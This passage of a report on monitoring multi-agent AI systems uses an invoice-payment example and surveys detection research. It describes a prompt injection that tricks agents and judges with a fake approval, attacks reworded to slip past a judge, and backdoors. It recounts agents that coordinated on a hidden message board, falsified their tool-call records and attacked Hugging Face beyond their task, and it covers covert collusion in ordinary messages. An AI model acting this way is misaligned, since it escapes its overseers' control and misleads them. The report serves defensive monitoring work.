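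Savings are smaller when the first stage is less selective. *StepShield* (2026) used fixed text patterns to settle 74 per cent of agents' steps and sent the rest to a judge, which cut the cost from about 30 cents per thousand steps to about 8. The share sent to the judge barely changed when the proportion of bad runs rose from 1 to 20 per cent. The cost therefore depends mostly on how complicated the normal work is, so it is fairly easy to predict.

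A cheaper judge may not be worth the savings. When Mohammadi replaced the 14-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer, the smaller model flagged all 100 correct runs.

Delay matters most when an action is hard to undo. Google's monitor runs alongside the agents, so it doesn't slow them down, but by the time it reports a problem, the payments agent may have sent the money. Developers can use its findings only to block later tool calls or stop a later turn.

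Anthropic took the opposite approach with auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic explains that a classifier running on one of its language models checks each action before the agent carries it out, replacing approval by a person. According to InfoQ (2026), a fast filter limits the delay by handling most tool calls and passing only the uncertain or risky ones to a deeper analysis. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the overhead at "a small number of extra tokens per tool call". Auto mode became the default on several paid plans in August 2026, so checking before each action is evidently practical at scale, at least for a coding agent working for one user.

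The invoice company could mix the two approaches. It could hold each payment for the three seconds a judge needs, a delay the supplier won't notice, and have the monitor review everything else afterwards.

### Inconsistent verdicts

A language model may clear a session on one reading and flag it on the next. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues that adding an unpredictable judge to an unpredictable agent compounds the instability. A detailed scoring guide helps, but the judge still has to apply it correctly and consistently.

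Majority voting has limits as a remedy. If a judge flags a bad session 60 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent runs will flag it 65 per cent of the time. If the judge misinterprets the session and flags it only 20 per cent of the time, the majority will flag it only 10 per cent of the time. Mohammadi found that using three votes tripled the number of calls with no measurable gain.

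Operators can also set a model to choose its most likely output every time, which makes its verdicts repeatable until something else changes. In Mohammadi's tests, the judge that saw only the reply flagged 34 to 76 per cent of faulty runs, depending on which of four kinds of fault they contained. With the same prompt on a newer version of the software that ran the model, it flagged 20 to 26 per cent. A company that had set its threshold before such an update would have to set it again.

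### Attacks on the judge

A judge has to read the messages in a session, so text written by an attacker could influence its verdict, which can't happen with a monitor that only counts messages.

In one attack that He and colleagues staged on Magentic-One, a user asked the agents to open a file. Text in the file said that the only way to see its contents was to run it as a program, followed by a fake conversation in which an agent asked whether this was safe and the user answered yes. The agents ran the program, which uploaded a private settings file to an outside server. A judge that lost track of where the file began and ended could mistake the fake approval for a real one and clear the session.

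He and colleagues admit that SentinelAgent may be inconsistent or vulnerable to hostile text, because it also relies on a language model. Their threat model still assumes that nobody has compromised the monitor.

Labelling the source of every piece of text makes such tricks harder, since the judge can see that the "yes" came from a file. Anthropic also scans what Claude Code's tools return and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. A monitor could give its judge similar warnings, but the judge might still ignore the labels or the warnings.

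Evidence is safer when the attacker can't write it. The written rule on new bank accounts already uses such evidence, so it can stop the fraudulent invoice without a judge. The request for 400 suppliers' bank details still needs a judge to decide whether it serves the task. Even then, the company should use its own records, not the agents' messages, to establish what the task is and who set it.

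## How far normal exchanges vary between runs, tasks and models

A baseline learned from past traffic can work only if normal exchanges resemble one another more than they resemble bad ones. Declared rules depend much less on this.

Normal exchanges vary because the same agents may handle the same task differently from one run to the next, different tasks need different exchanges, and different underlying models tend to communicate differently. A baseline that combines all this variation may become so broad that it includes bad sessions.

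Suppose the invoice company runs one test invoice through its agents ten times, and the sessions contain 4, 4, 6, 4, 4, 6, 4, 8, 4 and 6 messages. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.4. Nothing changed between the runs, so a monitor has to tolerate at least this much variation, and a real invoice that takes eight messages is no cause for suspicion.

Now suppose that half the company's traffic is invoices with a change of bank, which average 9 messages with the same standard deviation. When the company pools the two kinds, the variances add:

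total variance = average variance within each task + variance between the task averages

The pooled mean is 7 and the pooled variance is 2 + 4 = 6, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4. An ordinary invoice that takes 11 messages is 4.2 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary invoices, but only 1.6 above the pooled mean.

Ten repeats are also too few to set a strict threshold. If the company raises an alarm whenever a session scores higher than all ten, the next normal run has up to a 1 in 11 (9 per cent) chance of triggering it. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of no more than 1 per cent this way takes 99 repeats.

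### The same task, repeated

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured run-to-run variation in single agents that answered questions by searching a small set of documents. Each of four models attempted 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the fewest different action sequences per question, averaging 2.3, and Llama 3.1 70B produced the most, averaging 4.2. The gap between the longest and shortest runs of a question averaged 22 per cent of the longest run with Claude and 65 per cent with Llama. A 65 per cent gap would mean, for example, that the longest run took eight steps and the shortest about three.

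Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely output. Mehta also ran 20 of the questions five times each with the temperature at zero. Claude and Gemini 3 Pro then followed one sequence per question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and Llama 2.3. Accuracy hardly changed. The company can therefore narrow a baseline by lowering the temperature, but only for agents whose settings it controls.

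Some parts of a trace repeat much more reliably than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. The tools were simulated and always gave the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. This formula compares the order of tool calls in two runs:

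similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other ÷ length of the longer sequence)

If one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates a meeting, and another run skips the contact, the similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. The details that agents passed to the tools, such as dates and search phrases, had an average overlap of 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5 per cent of the time.

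The order of tool calls is a better basis for a baseline than their details. Exact wording is no use, although comparing embeddings instead reduces the problem.

Yagubyan calls the variation in details benign because it didn't predict which tasks failed. That is reasonable for search phrases and date formats. In the fraudulent invoice session, however, the account number matters most. It should be the same in every run of the same invoice, although the company should expect search phrases to vary.

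Runs tend to diverge early. In the same experiments, 60 per cent of first differences appeared in the first two steps, and Yagubyan suggests a lightweight monitor that compares only the first two tool calls with a reference run. Such a monitor would detect much of the variation, but honest runs also vary. When Mehta used agreement at the second step to predict whether an agent's majority answer would be correct, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.60, which is close to chance.

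Variation over all ten runs was more informative. Agents were right on 82 to 87 per cent of the questions where they took at most two different paths, and on 41 to 65 per cent of those where they took four or more. Hard questions explain part of the gap, because they cause both mistakes and variation. Before launch, the company could run each test invoice several times and look more closely at any kind of invoice whose runs diverge. It can't do this with live invoices, because it should pay each one only once.

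Long sessions are harder to predict. *ARIA* (2026) describes agents that test the screens in cars. When the researchers ran six scenarios five times each, those with one to three navigation steps came out the same every time, while those with more than seven were less stable. A small chance of variation at each step would produce this pattern. If an agent takes the usual step 95 per cent of the time, regardless of what came before, it will follow the usual path through three steps in 86 per cent of runs and through ten steps in only 60 per cent. In practice, each output becomes the next input, as Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, so the real effect may be larger or smaller.

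### Different tasks and different models

Vague instructions increase the variation between runs. In Yagubyan's experiments, the overlap in tool details was 0.72 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The similarity in tool order fell from 0.89 to 0.79. A baseline should therefore be easier to set for the invoice company, whose jobs are narrow and well defined, than for general-purpose assistants.

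The kind of task also changes how long a normal run is, and the size of the change depends on the model. Mehta ran the same four models on 50 software bugs, five times each. The last column gives the standard deviation between repeated runs as a percentage of the mean.

| Underlying model | Average steps, questions | Average steps, software bugs | Variation between repeats, software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
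| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 10.5 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 27.9 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.1 | 53.3 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.4 | 81.8 | 47% |

The models behave almost identically on the questions, but Gemini takes nearly eight times as many steps as GPT-5 on the bugs. GPT-5's repeated runs of a bug vary by about three steps, so a baseline built on them would classify an average Claude run, which is more than 40 steps longer, as highly abnormal. Yet Claude is the most consistent of the four models. Since a model's runs can be long without being erratic, a monitor needs both the usual length and the usual spread for each model.

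Models also differ in how often they send messages. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports on agents from six models that had no assigned task but could contact an operator. Over three runs per model, the models' averages ranged from 0.7 to 8.3 messages per run.

How two agents converse depends on the pairing as well as on the individual models. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) had a designer agent and a programmer agent write a game based on the Fibonacci numbers. They tried 12 pairings of openly available models and let each conversation run for up to 10,000 rounds. When both agents ran on Qwen3, they repeated themselves for 92 rounds, compared with 9,678 when the programmer ran on DeepSeek-R1 instead. A baseline for a designer running on Qwen3 therefore needs to specify the programmer's model.

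Repetition can occur even in a successful exchange. The only pair that reached a correct program and kept it, with DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, also repeated itself for 7,655 rounds. Unlike a real workflow, the experiment had no rule for stopping when the job was done.

Basu and colleagues ran each pairing twice and saw no substantial difference between the two runs. This gives some support to keeping a separate baseline for each pairing, but two runs can't show how wide the normal spread is. The number of pairings also grows quickly with the number of models. If each of two agents could run on any of four models, their exchange alone would need up to 16 baselines.

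### Testing a learned baseline on failed runs

None of these measurements directly compares normal variation with the difference between good and bad sessions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) comes closest. It studies silent failures, in which an agent stops before finishing the job but raises no error and gives a fluent reply.

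The SILENT-Bench corpus builds on a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer. For the main detection test, the agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and Qwen2.5-32B played the customer. Of the 660 runs, 64 succeeded and served as the trusted traces.

Failures outnumbered successes by more than nine to one in this corpus, so a baseline trained on all the traffic would have treated giving up as normal. Naagarajan and Streif avoided this by choosing trusted runs based on their outcomes, which a company can do only if it can check those outcomes independently.

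Their main detector reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to each output. It works as follows:

1. Just before each of the agent's actions, the detector records 4,096 of these numbers.
2. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each number across the trusted runs.
3. It scores each step of a new run by its typical distance from those means.
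4. It gives the whole run the score of its most unusual step.

The formula for a step is:

distance = √(average of ((value − trusted mean) ÷ trusted standard deviation)²)

If there were only three numbers, and they were 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their means, the distance would be √((1 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3) = 1.73. When the detector scores a trusted run, it leaves that run out of the means, because including it would make the run look more normal than it should.

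Naagarajan and Streif compared this score with simpler signals. Text similarity measures how close the embedding of the agent's messages is to the average for trusted runs. An LLM judge, Mistral-Small-24B, read the transcript and estimated the probability that the run had failed. The table gives the AUROC for each signal.

| Signal | Both domains | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
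| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text similarity | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Judge model | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Internal activations are clearly the best signal, and they work about equally well in both domains, but most companies couldn't use them. The invoice company, for example, won't have access to the activations if it rents its models from a commercial provider or if an outside vendor runs one of the agents.

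The judge did no better than chance at telling successful runs from failed ones. It labelled 99 per cent of runs failures, so the researchers scored the probability behind each verdict instead, but that did not rank the runs usefully either. The judge had no access to the database, and successful runs could end with the same polite hand-off to a human as failed ones. The test used one model with one prompt, and a judge that could check the records might do much better.

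Detectors that use a model's internal activations succeed partly because some failures leave a visible trace. Adjusting for transcript length lowered AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679. When runs from several batches were combined and limited to those in which no tool had returned an error (73 failures and 62 successes), AUROC was 0.624. On truly silent failures, even a detector with access to the model's internals is only modestly better than guessing.

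The distance score is also a poor guide to where a run went wrong. In an earlier batch, the highest-scoring step was labelled decisive in 53 per cent of airline failures and 12 per cent of retail failures. Always choosing the last step matched the label in 88 and 96 per cent respectively, because most of the agents gave up and the label then marks the point where they did, usually at the end. The 96 per cent therefore reflects how the researchers assigned the labels more than any ability to find mistakes.

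### What length and wording depend on

In the airline runs, failing agents worked longer before giving up, so a long transcript suggested failure. In the retail runs, failing agents wrote slightly shorter transcripts than successful ones. A rule that flags long sessions would therefore help in the airline runs but do slightly worse than chance (0.456) in the retail runs. Only 18 of the 64 successes were in retail, too few to show that failures there are really shorter. Still, the company can't assume that a rule learned from one workflow will work in another.

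Text similarity has an AUROC of 0.551 over both domains combined, which is lower than in either domain alone. Pooling the domains apparently hid a difference that was visible within each one, which is another reason to keep separate baselines for separate workflows.

More surprisingly, the AUROC of text similarity fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when Naagarajan and Streif changed the model playing the customer from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Qwen2.5-32B. The AUROC of internal activations went from 0.781 to 0.810. They compared an earlier batch of 165 runs with 150 new ones, and the agent was set to choose its most likely output each time in both.

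The text measure used only the agent's own messages, so the new customer must have affected it by changing the agent's replies. An agent's normal messages therefore depend on who is writing to it. The size of the drop is uncertain because the batches contained only 21 and 13 successes. Text similarity still reached 0.745 on the airline runs with the new customer, so it remained somewhat useful there.

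The text would probably change again with real customers. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports that agents playing the user take fewer turns than people do and write much more in each. A baseline built only on simulated customers may therefore fit real ones badly.

### From one agent to two

Naagarajan and Streif tested one agent at a time with a simulated customer and describe long workflows with several agents as untested, so their AUROC figures don't carry over to the invoice company. The customer experiment probably matters for pairs of agents, because an orchestrator that writes to a retrieval agent has much the same role as the simulated customer. If the company changes the orchestrator's underlying model, it should expect the retrieval agent's normal messages to change too, even if that agent is unchanged.

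The finding about length needs more caution. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) studied pairs of agents playing a game in which one describes an object and the other identifies it. Failed rounds tended to be much longer than successful ones, as in the airline runs. But some failed rounds ended only when the agents ran out of time, so they were almost bound to be long. In a workflow where a confused agent can hand the job to a person, failures could just as easily be short.

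### What security staff report

Companies report mixed success in defining normal behaviour for their agents. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, surveyed security staff for its *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report*. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective. Only about half of the organisations kept baselines for agents, compared with 76 per cent for user sign-ins. Respondents most often cited false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles.

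IT Brew reports that the sample was 525 people from organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and that 87 per cent of them said behavioural baselining in general was mostly or fully in operation. Abnormal AI benefits if readers conclude that agents need more monitoring. The answers are also opinions about effectiveness, with no detection or false-positive rates to check them against.

The survey also doesn't show that variable behaviour is the cause. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that organisations struggle because they lack a good inventory of their agents and clear rules for governing them. A company that doesn't know which agents it has can't build baselines for them, even if they behave consistently.

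### The measurement that would settle it

The missing experiment would compare the distance between two normal sessions with the distance between a normal session and a bad one, for pairs of agents doing real work. The invoice company could run it on a test system where no money moves:

1. Choose a few representative invoices and run each about 100 times with the same models and settings.
2. Repeat this with other kinds of job, such as refunds and changes of bank.
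3. Change the underlying model of one agent at a time.
4. Stage failures and attacks on the same jobs, with the same models.
5. Record message counts, order, timing and text for every session, and see where the bad sessions fall.

Richard and colleagues include measured run-to-run variance among the narrower claims about agents that testing could still support, even where it can't support broad claims about a whole system. The results would also show what kind of learned baseline is worth building:

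| Where the bad sessions fall | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Within the spread of repeated runs | Use a rule or a judge, because a baseline on that feature can't detect them |
| Outside that spread, but within the spread between tasks | Keep a separate baseline for each kind of task |
| Outside the spread between tasks, but within the spread between models | Keep a separate baseline for each combination of models |
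| Outside all of these | Use one pooled baseline |

Whether an abnormal exchange stands out from normal variation will probably depend on the feature measured. Two agents caught in a loop may send far more messages than any normal pair. The fraudulent invoice session has six messages, the same number as an honest invoice session with one clarification, so message count would not expose it, however much past traffic was available for comparison.

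## Whether harmful and failed sessions look unusual

A baseline is no use if bad sessions look just like normal ones, however regular the normal ones are. How often bad sessions look normal depends on what went wrong. An agent may make an honest error, such as reading the wrong line of a purchase order. Somebody may manipulate an agent or take it over, as the fraudster does with the letter in the invoice example. Or the agents may start to coordinate in a way that nobody authorised, without any outsider. A detector that works well against one of these problems can be useless against another.

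### Honest errors

The fullest evidence on honest errors comes from MAADBench, the escape-room benchmark by Ma and colleagues. Finding the wrong steps in a trace normally means paying people to read it. The team estimates that labelling one earlier collection cost about $38 a trace, so labelling their own 5,200 traces at that rate would have cost nearly $200,000. They avoided this cost by building every task from small pieces with known answers.

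One room, for example, contains a thermometer and a note with two short programs to run in order. It also contains a fake note, whose program won't run because its brackets are mismatched, and a fake thermometer that reads −218°C although the room is at a comfortable temperature. The agents choose a puzzle, find the real clue, solve it, read the right instrument, call a tool, apply the result and check the puzzle. The software that generated the room has the right answer for each step, so it can label every action right or wrong without a human or an LLM judge.

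The team generated 200 rooms at four levels of difficulty, half built around maths problems and half around code. Groups of agents attempted every room with and without tools, on five underlying models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Opus ran once at its default settings and the others ran at three temperatures, which produced the 5,200 traces. Even Opus, the most successful model, completed only 48 per cent of the rooms.

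The comparison of 25 detection methods used only runs with the temperature at zero. The best AUROC rose from 0.60 without labels to 0.88 with full labels (see the table near the start of the report). The best unsupervised detectors were judges running on Google's Gemma 4 models. They scored 0.54 to 0.60, and the larger models were not clearly better than the smaller ones. Among detectors trained on normal actions alone, two graph-based methods had very different results: DOMINANT reached 0.70, while TAM scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The best supervised detector was XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

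Part of the advantage of labels may be that detectors learn from them which types of step tend to go wrong. Across the five models, agents failed at 41 per cent of the steps where they applied a result but only about 1 per cent of the steps where they checked the puzzle. A detector that had learned this could rank actions fairly well by type of step, without recognising errors in them.

Labels may not help if they come from traffic unlike the traffic being monitored. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a supervised detector that was developed on about 35,000 synthetic traces and had a false-positive rate of 66.7 per cent on benign data.

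The invoice company could copy the design to label steps cheaply, by running test invoices for which it already knows the right purchase order, amount and account, and having software mark each step. It would need to do this again whenever it changed an agent's underlying model, because models fail at different steps. DeepSeek-R1 always chose the right puzzle but found the real clue only 46 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 chose the right puzzle only 66 per cent of the time but found the real clue 98 per cent of the time.

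### Errors that ruin the task

Depending on the model, between 8 and 30 per cent of errors in MAADBench did no lasting harm, because the agents solved the puzzle anyway. The rest occurred in puzzles that the agents failed.

Unsupervised and one-class detectors often had more trouble with the errors in failed puzzles, even after the team set aside harmless formatting errors, which are easy to catch. Supervised detectors, which learn from labels, did better on the errors in failed puzzles, reaching 0.80 to 0.88.

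Ma and colleagues explain that a fatal error can look plausible when it happens. Errors in applying the final result always ruined the puzzle, but a wrong result can be as well formed as a right one. In the invoice company, an agent that requests a payment of £1,540 instead of £1,450 sends a message of the usual length, at the usual time, for a believable amount. An agent that opens an irrelevant file before finding the right one does no damage but leaves an extra tool call in the trace. A detector without labels can only measure how unusual a step is, so it would be more likely to flag the harmless extra call than the wrong payment request.

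Planning errors are an exception. Choosing the wrong puzzle to attempt next never ruined the puzzle itself, yet these errors were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across methods. The right choice depends on how the puzzles in the room relate to one another, and the step itself contains little information about that.

Successful sessions can also be abnormal. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled 31,264 runs by single agents on a public set of tool-use tasks. Of the runs that passed the task's test, 9.3 per cent still contained a process fault, such as the agent ignoring an error or writing to an outside system before resolving an ambiguity. Most of the labels came from an automated procedure, which agreed with human labels on 93 per cent of a sample of 300.

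This matters for anyone who picks trusted traces by their outcomes, as Naagarajan and Streif did for their baseline. If the invoice company's traffic were similar, about one in eleven of its trusted traces would contain behaviour it doesn't want to treat as normal. A language model asked to remove those traces could also discard many good ones. In the same study, models without special training flagged 42 to 50 per cent of runs, although only 14.8 per cent had a fault label.

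### The first error in a chain

One error often causes others. In MAADBench, agents that misread a clue often went on to solve it wrongly, call a tool with the wrong input and apply the wrong result. Ma and colleagues measured how often detectors caught the first, middle and last errors in all puzzles with more than one wrong action.

Detectors caught a smaller share of first errors than of similar errors in general, by up to 4 percentage points. They caught a larger share of errors in the middle, by up to 12 points for supervised detectors, which had the largest gain. Results for the last error were mixed.

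A likely reason is that the first error follows normal inputs, while later ones build on something that is already wrong. Suppose the retrieval agent opens the file of a supplier with a similar name and returns correctly formatted bank details, so the session still looks normal. Then the payments agent reports that the account name doesn't match, the orchestrator asks again, and the retrieval agent returns the same details. Comparing the session with a baseline could now show the extra messages and repeated requests.

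The effect on first errors is small, so detectors can still catch some of them. But a reviewer who gets an alarm should read backwards from the flagged step, because the cause may be several messages earlier. The delay also matters when the next step is hard to undo. If the account name had matched, the first sign of trouble might have been a complaint from the unpaid supplier.

Nobody attacked the agents in MAADBench, so these results can't show how well the same methods would detect a manipulated agent. The benchmark also covers only one way of organising agents. Its messages follow a fixed format, which real agents' messages may not.

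### Manipulation spread over several sessions

Staged attacks seem easier to detect than honest errors. G-Safeguard, the supervised graph detector, scored 0.83 on MAADBench with full labels, well below its results on Pan and colleagues' staged attacks. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because one scores single actions and the other scores agents.

If an attacker can spread the work over several sessions, each one may look normal. Suppose that in March somebody asks the invoice company's agents to update a supplier's telephone number, which company policy allows. In April an invoice arrives with new bank details. Staff follow the rule and ring the number on file to confirm the account, and the fraudster answers. Both sessions are short, ordinary and within the rules, so only someone who connects them can see the fraud.

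*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. Each of its 54 scenarios is a series of sessions with an agent in one of seven roles, such as customer support or code review. A written policy for each role defines what counts as a violation. In 26 scenarios, an attack unfolds across sessions among ordinary traffic. Another 14 contain only ordinary work, and the last 14 contain legitimate work whose overall pattern resembles an attack, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request.

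In the benchmark's original version, a judge that reads one session at a time can catch every attack, because at least one session in each attack openly breaks the policy. For the harder version, a second language model reworded the sessions that this judge had flagged, keeping concrete details such as file names and addresses, until the judge passed them or six attempts had failed. After the rewording, the judge flagged no sessions in 12 of the 26 attacks.

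Azarafrooz compared three ways of showing the sessions to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judge read each session alone, another read the full log of all the sessions, and the third read a memory of up to 50 entries, which ranks messages by how surprising they are.

| What the judge reads | Attacks caught, original (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms, attack-shaped work (of 14) |
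|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| The limited memory | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The judge that read the full log caught five of the 12 attacks that had become invisible within single sessions, but it missed six others that the single-session judge still caught. The logs took up less than 15 per cent of the text the model could accept, so they were well within its limit. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, in which a few suspicious sessions get lost among many that look authorised.

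The limited memory did best on the reworded attacks, but it's unclear why. The paper reports that no attack scenario had more than 40 messages, so unless the memory stores messages in pieces, it had little to leave out. The judge that used this memory also had different instructions, and either those or the reordering of the messages could explain part of the improvement.

The sample is also small. Catching 19 of 26 attacks is compatible with a true detection rate of about 54 to 86 per cent, and catching 13 with a rate of about 32 to 68 per cent. The scenarios are synthetic, and the judge and the rewriter both came from Anthropic. Azarafrooz asks readers to treat the results as directional.

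The benchmark tested judges rather than learned baselines, but a baseline confined to one session would have the same blind spot. If the evidence lies in how March and April relate, it can't be found by measuring April alone. The company has to keep some information from earlier sessions, though for known risks this can be very little. For example, a rule that staff may not confirm an account through contact details changed in the past 90 days would stop the telephone fraud, and the company would need to store only the date of the last change.

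Giving a monitor a longer memory doesn't help with every kind of manipulation. A backdoor hidden in a model's weights involves no build-up for the monitor to record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* adds that even after the trigger arrives, a monitor without information about the trigger can't distinguish the agent's response from intended behaviour.

### Coordination outside the recorded channels

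In the benchmark's original version, the limited memory missed only one attack, in which several agents coordinated tacitly. The full-log judge missed it too. Both read messages from users, but the evidence was in how the agents' actions related to one another. A large real incident in July 2026 raised a harder problem because the agents were talking to one another where nobody expected messages.

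OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. It intended each agent to work alone, but the agents shared a package store from which they could install software. Some agents whose tasks turned out to be impossible noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages in the store's cache. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

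The investigators used data from OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of it. They estimate that their transcripts covered just over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

Nobody has published a test of what a baseline of agent traffic could have detected, so this has to be inferred from the report.

A monitor that watched only the channels intended for communication would have detected nothing unusual, because isolated agents normally exchange no messages and the count in those channels would have stayed at zero. A communication graph would have shown 1,200 nodes with no edges, matching the isolation OpenAI intended.

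A baseline for the package store would have had more unusual activity to detect. The board had about 1.2 million cache entries, or roughly 1,000 per agent, which seems far more than installing software should need. But most of the entries were fragments of about 6,000 files. Apart from the files, the board held about 63,000 messages, or some 50 per agent over several days. A count of cache entries might therefore have exposed the agents that shared files but not those that only wrote short messages.

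The baseline would also have needed a period of ordinary use to learn from. The same part of the cache held about 18.8 million other entries, and Wijk and colleagues judged from an initial inspection that under 5 per cent looked like ordinary use. OpenAI researchers told them that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. A baseline learned from the weeks before the attack could easily have included some of this activity as normal.

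Comparing agents with one another, as BlindGuard does, might have made things worse. Of 533 agents already on the board before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, so the unusual agents in that group were the ones that stayed out. The comparison would have made more sense across the whole test, which launched tens of thousands of agents.

The activity had left evidence in each agent's own trace, but as tool calls rather than messages to another agent. OpenAI later found 1,196 of the relevant transcripts by searching their text for the board's location, which was easy only because somebody already knew the location. Without that knowledge, a monitor could still have looked for a more general sign, such as many agents reading entries that other agents had just written, if it could match one agent's writes with another's reads.

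Even then, the traces were not wholly reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agent had falsified at least one tool call, so the record showed a different command or result from the real one. The investigators found only obvious, small-scale tests of this, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. Records kept by the package store or the network would be safer if agents couldn't reach those too, but agents did eventually obtain administrator access to the store. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

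A judge that compared each trace with its task would probably have had the strongest evidence. The agents' instructions limited them to one intended vulnerability, and in their recorded reasoning they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on runs from the incident and reported that the system would have flagged activity in them. Because those runs were already known to be bad, the test can't show how many harmless ones the system would flag.

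Judges can also be too sympathetic. The AI agents that helped with the investigation often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the innocent-looking explanation submitted with it was deceptive.

Better detection alone might not have stopped the attack. A security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous agents had attacked it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected, and realised only on 20 July that the agents were its own.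 OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it.

### Coordination hidden in permitted messages

Agents could also coordinate through channels that the operator records, by hiding a second meaning in ordinary messages. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which this behaviour emerged from badly specified rewards and survived paraphrasing of the messages. It describes detection without access to the models as an open problem. A baseline of message counts, timing or topics would show little evidence of this coordination if the agents kept all three normal.

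Where the models' internal states are accessible, they may reveal more than the messages do. In *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), a monitor that read the internal states of agents bidding in a simulated auction detected collusion with an average AUROC of 0.993 when all the bidders ran on the same model, and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) flags agents as compromised when their internal activations lie far from the average for normal runs.

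These methods still compare agents with a baseline, but the baseline consists of internal states instead of traffic. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) recommends using them alongside message monitoring, and says detectors need testing on collusion that emerges by itself as well as on collusion that researchers ask for. The invoice company can't use these methods, or the activation-based detector described earlier, if it rents its models.

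### Which view of normal suits which target

Comparing sessions with past traffic works best for finding trouble that changes how much the agents do or what they write about, such as loops, repeated retries and many staged attacks. It works poorly for honest errors, because the serious ones are often a believable value in a well-formed message. Judges without access to the facts do no better on these errors. The invoice company would catch more of them by using software to compare each payment with the purchase order, and by training a detector on test invoices with known answers.

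Declared rules are the most dependable protection against manipulated agents when the company can name the harmful step. The rules have to cover more than the current session, as the changed telephone number shows. A judge is more useful for requests that are legitimate in one task but not in another, provided it has access to what earlier sessions changed. A learned baseline can add some protection against attacks that nobody thought to write a rule for.

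A declared workflow can also help detect unsanctioned coordination, because it can specify that two agents should have no contact. Past traffic can't reliably show this if the agents have been in contact all along. But using the declaration this way depends on a complete list of the places where contact could occur. For the invoice company, that list would include the supplier database, shared folders and any notes field that one agent can write and another can read. A baseline of how agents normally use each place would then help detect contact there, even though none of these places was built for messages.

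## How many alarms are true at realistic rates

Bad sessions may be so rare that even a good detector's alarms are mostly false. Suppose the invoice company's agents handle 100,000 sessions a month and 10 of them are bad, a base rate of 0.01 per cent. The company's detector catches 90 per cent of bad sessions and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, which is better than most of the detectors described so far. Each month it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 9 ÷ 1,009, or 0.9 per cent.

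For half the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only nine false ones, which means a false-positive rate of 9 ÷ 99,990, or about 0.009 per cent. Catching more bad sessions would hardly help, because precision would rise only to 1.0 per cent even if the detector caught all ten.

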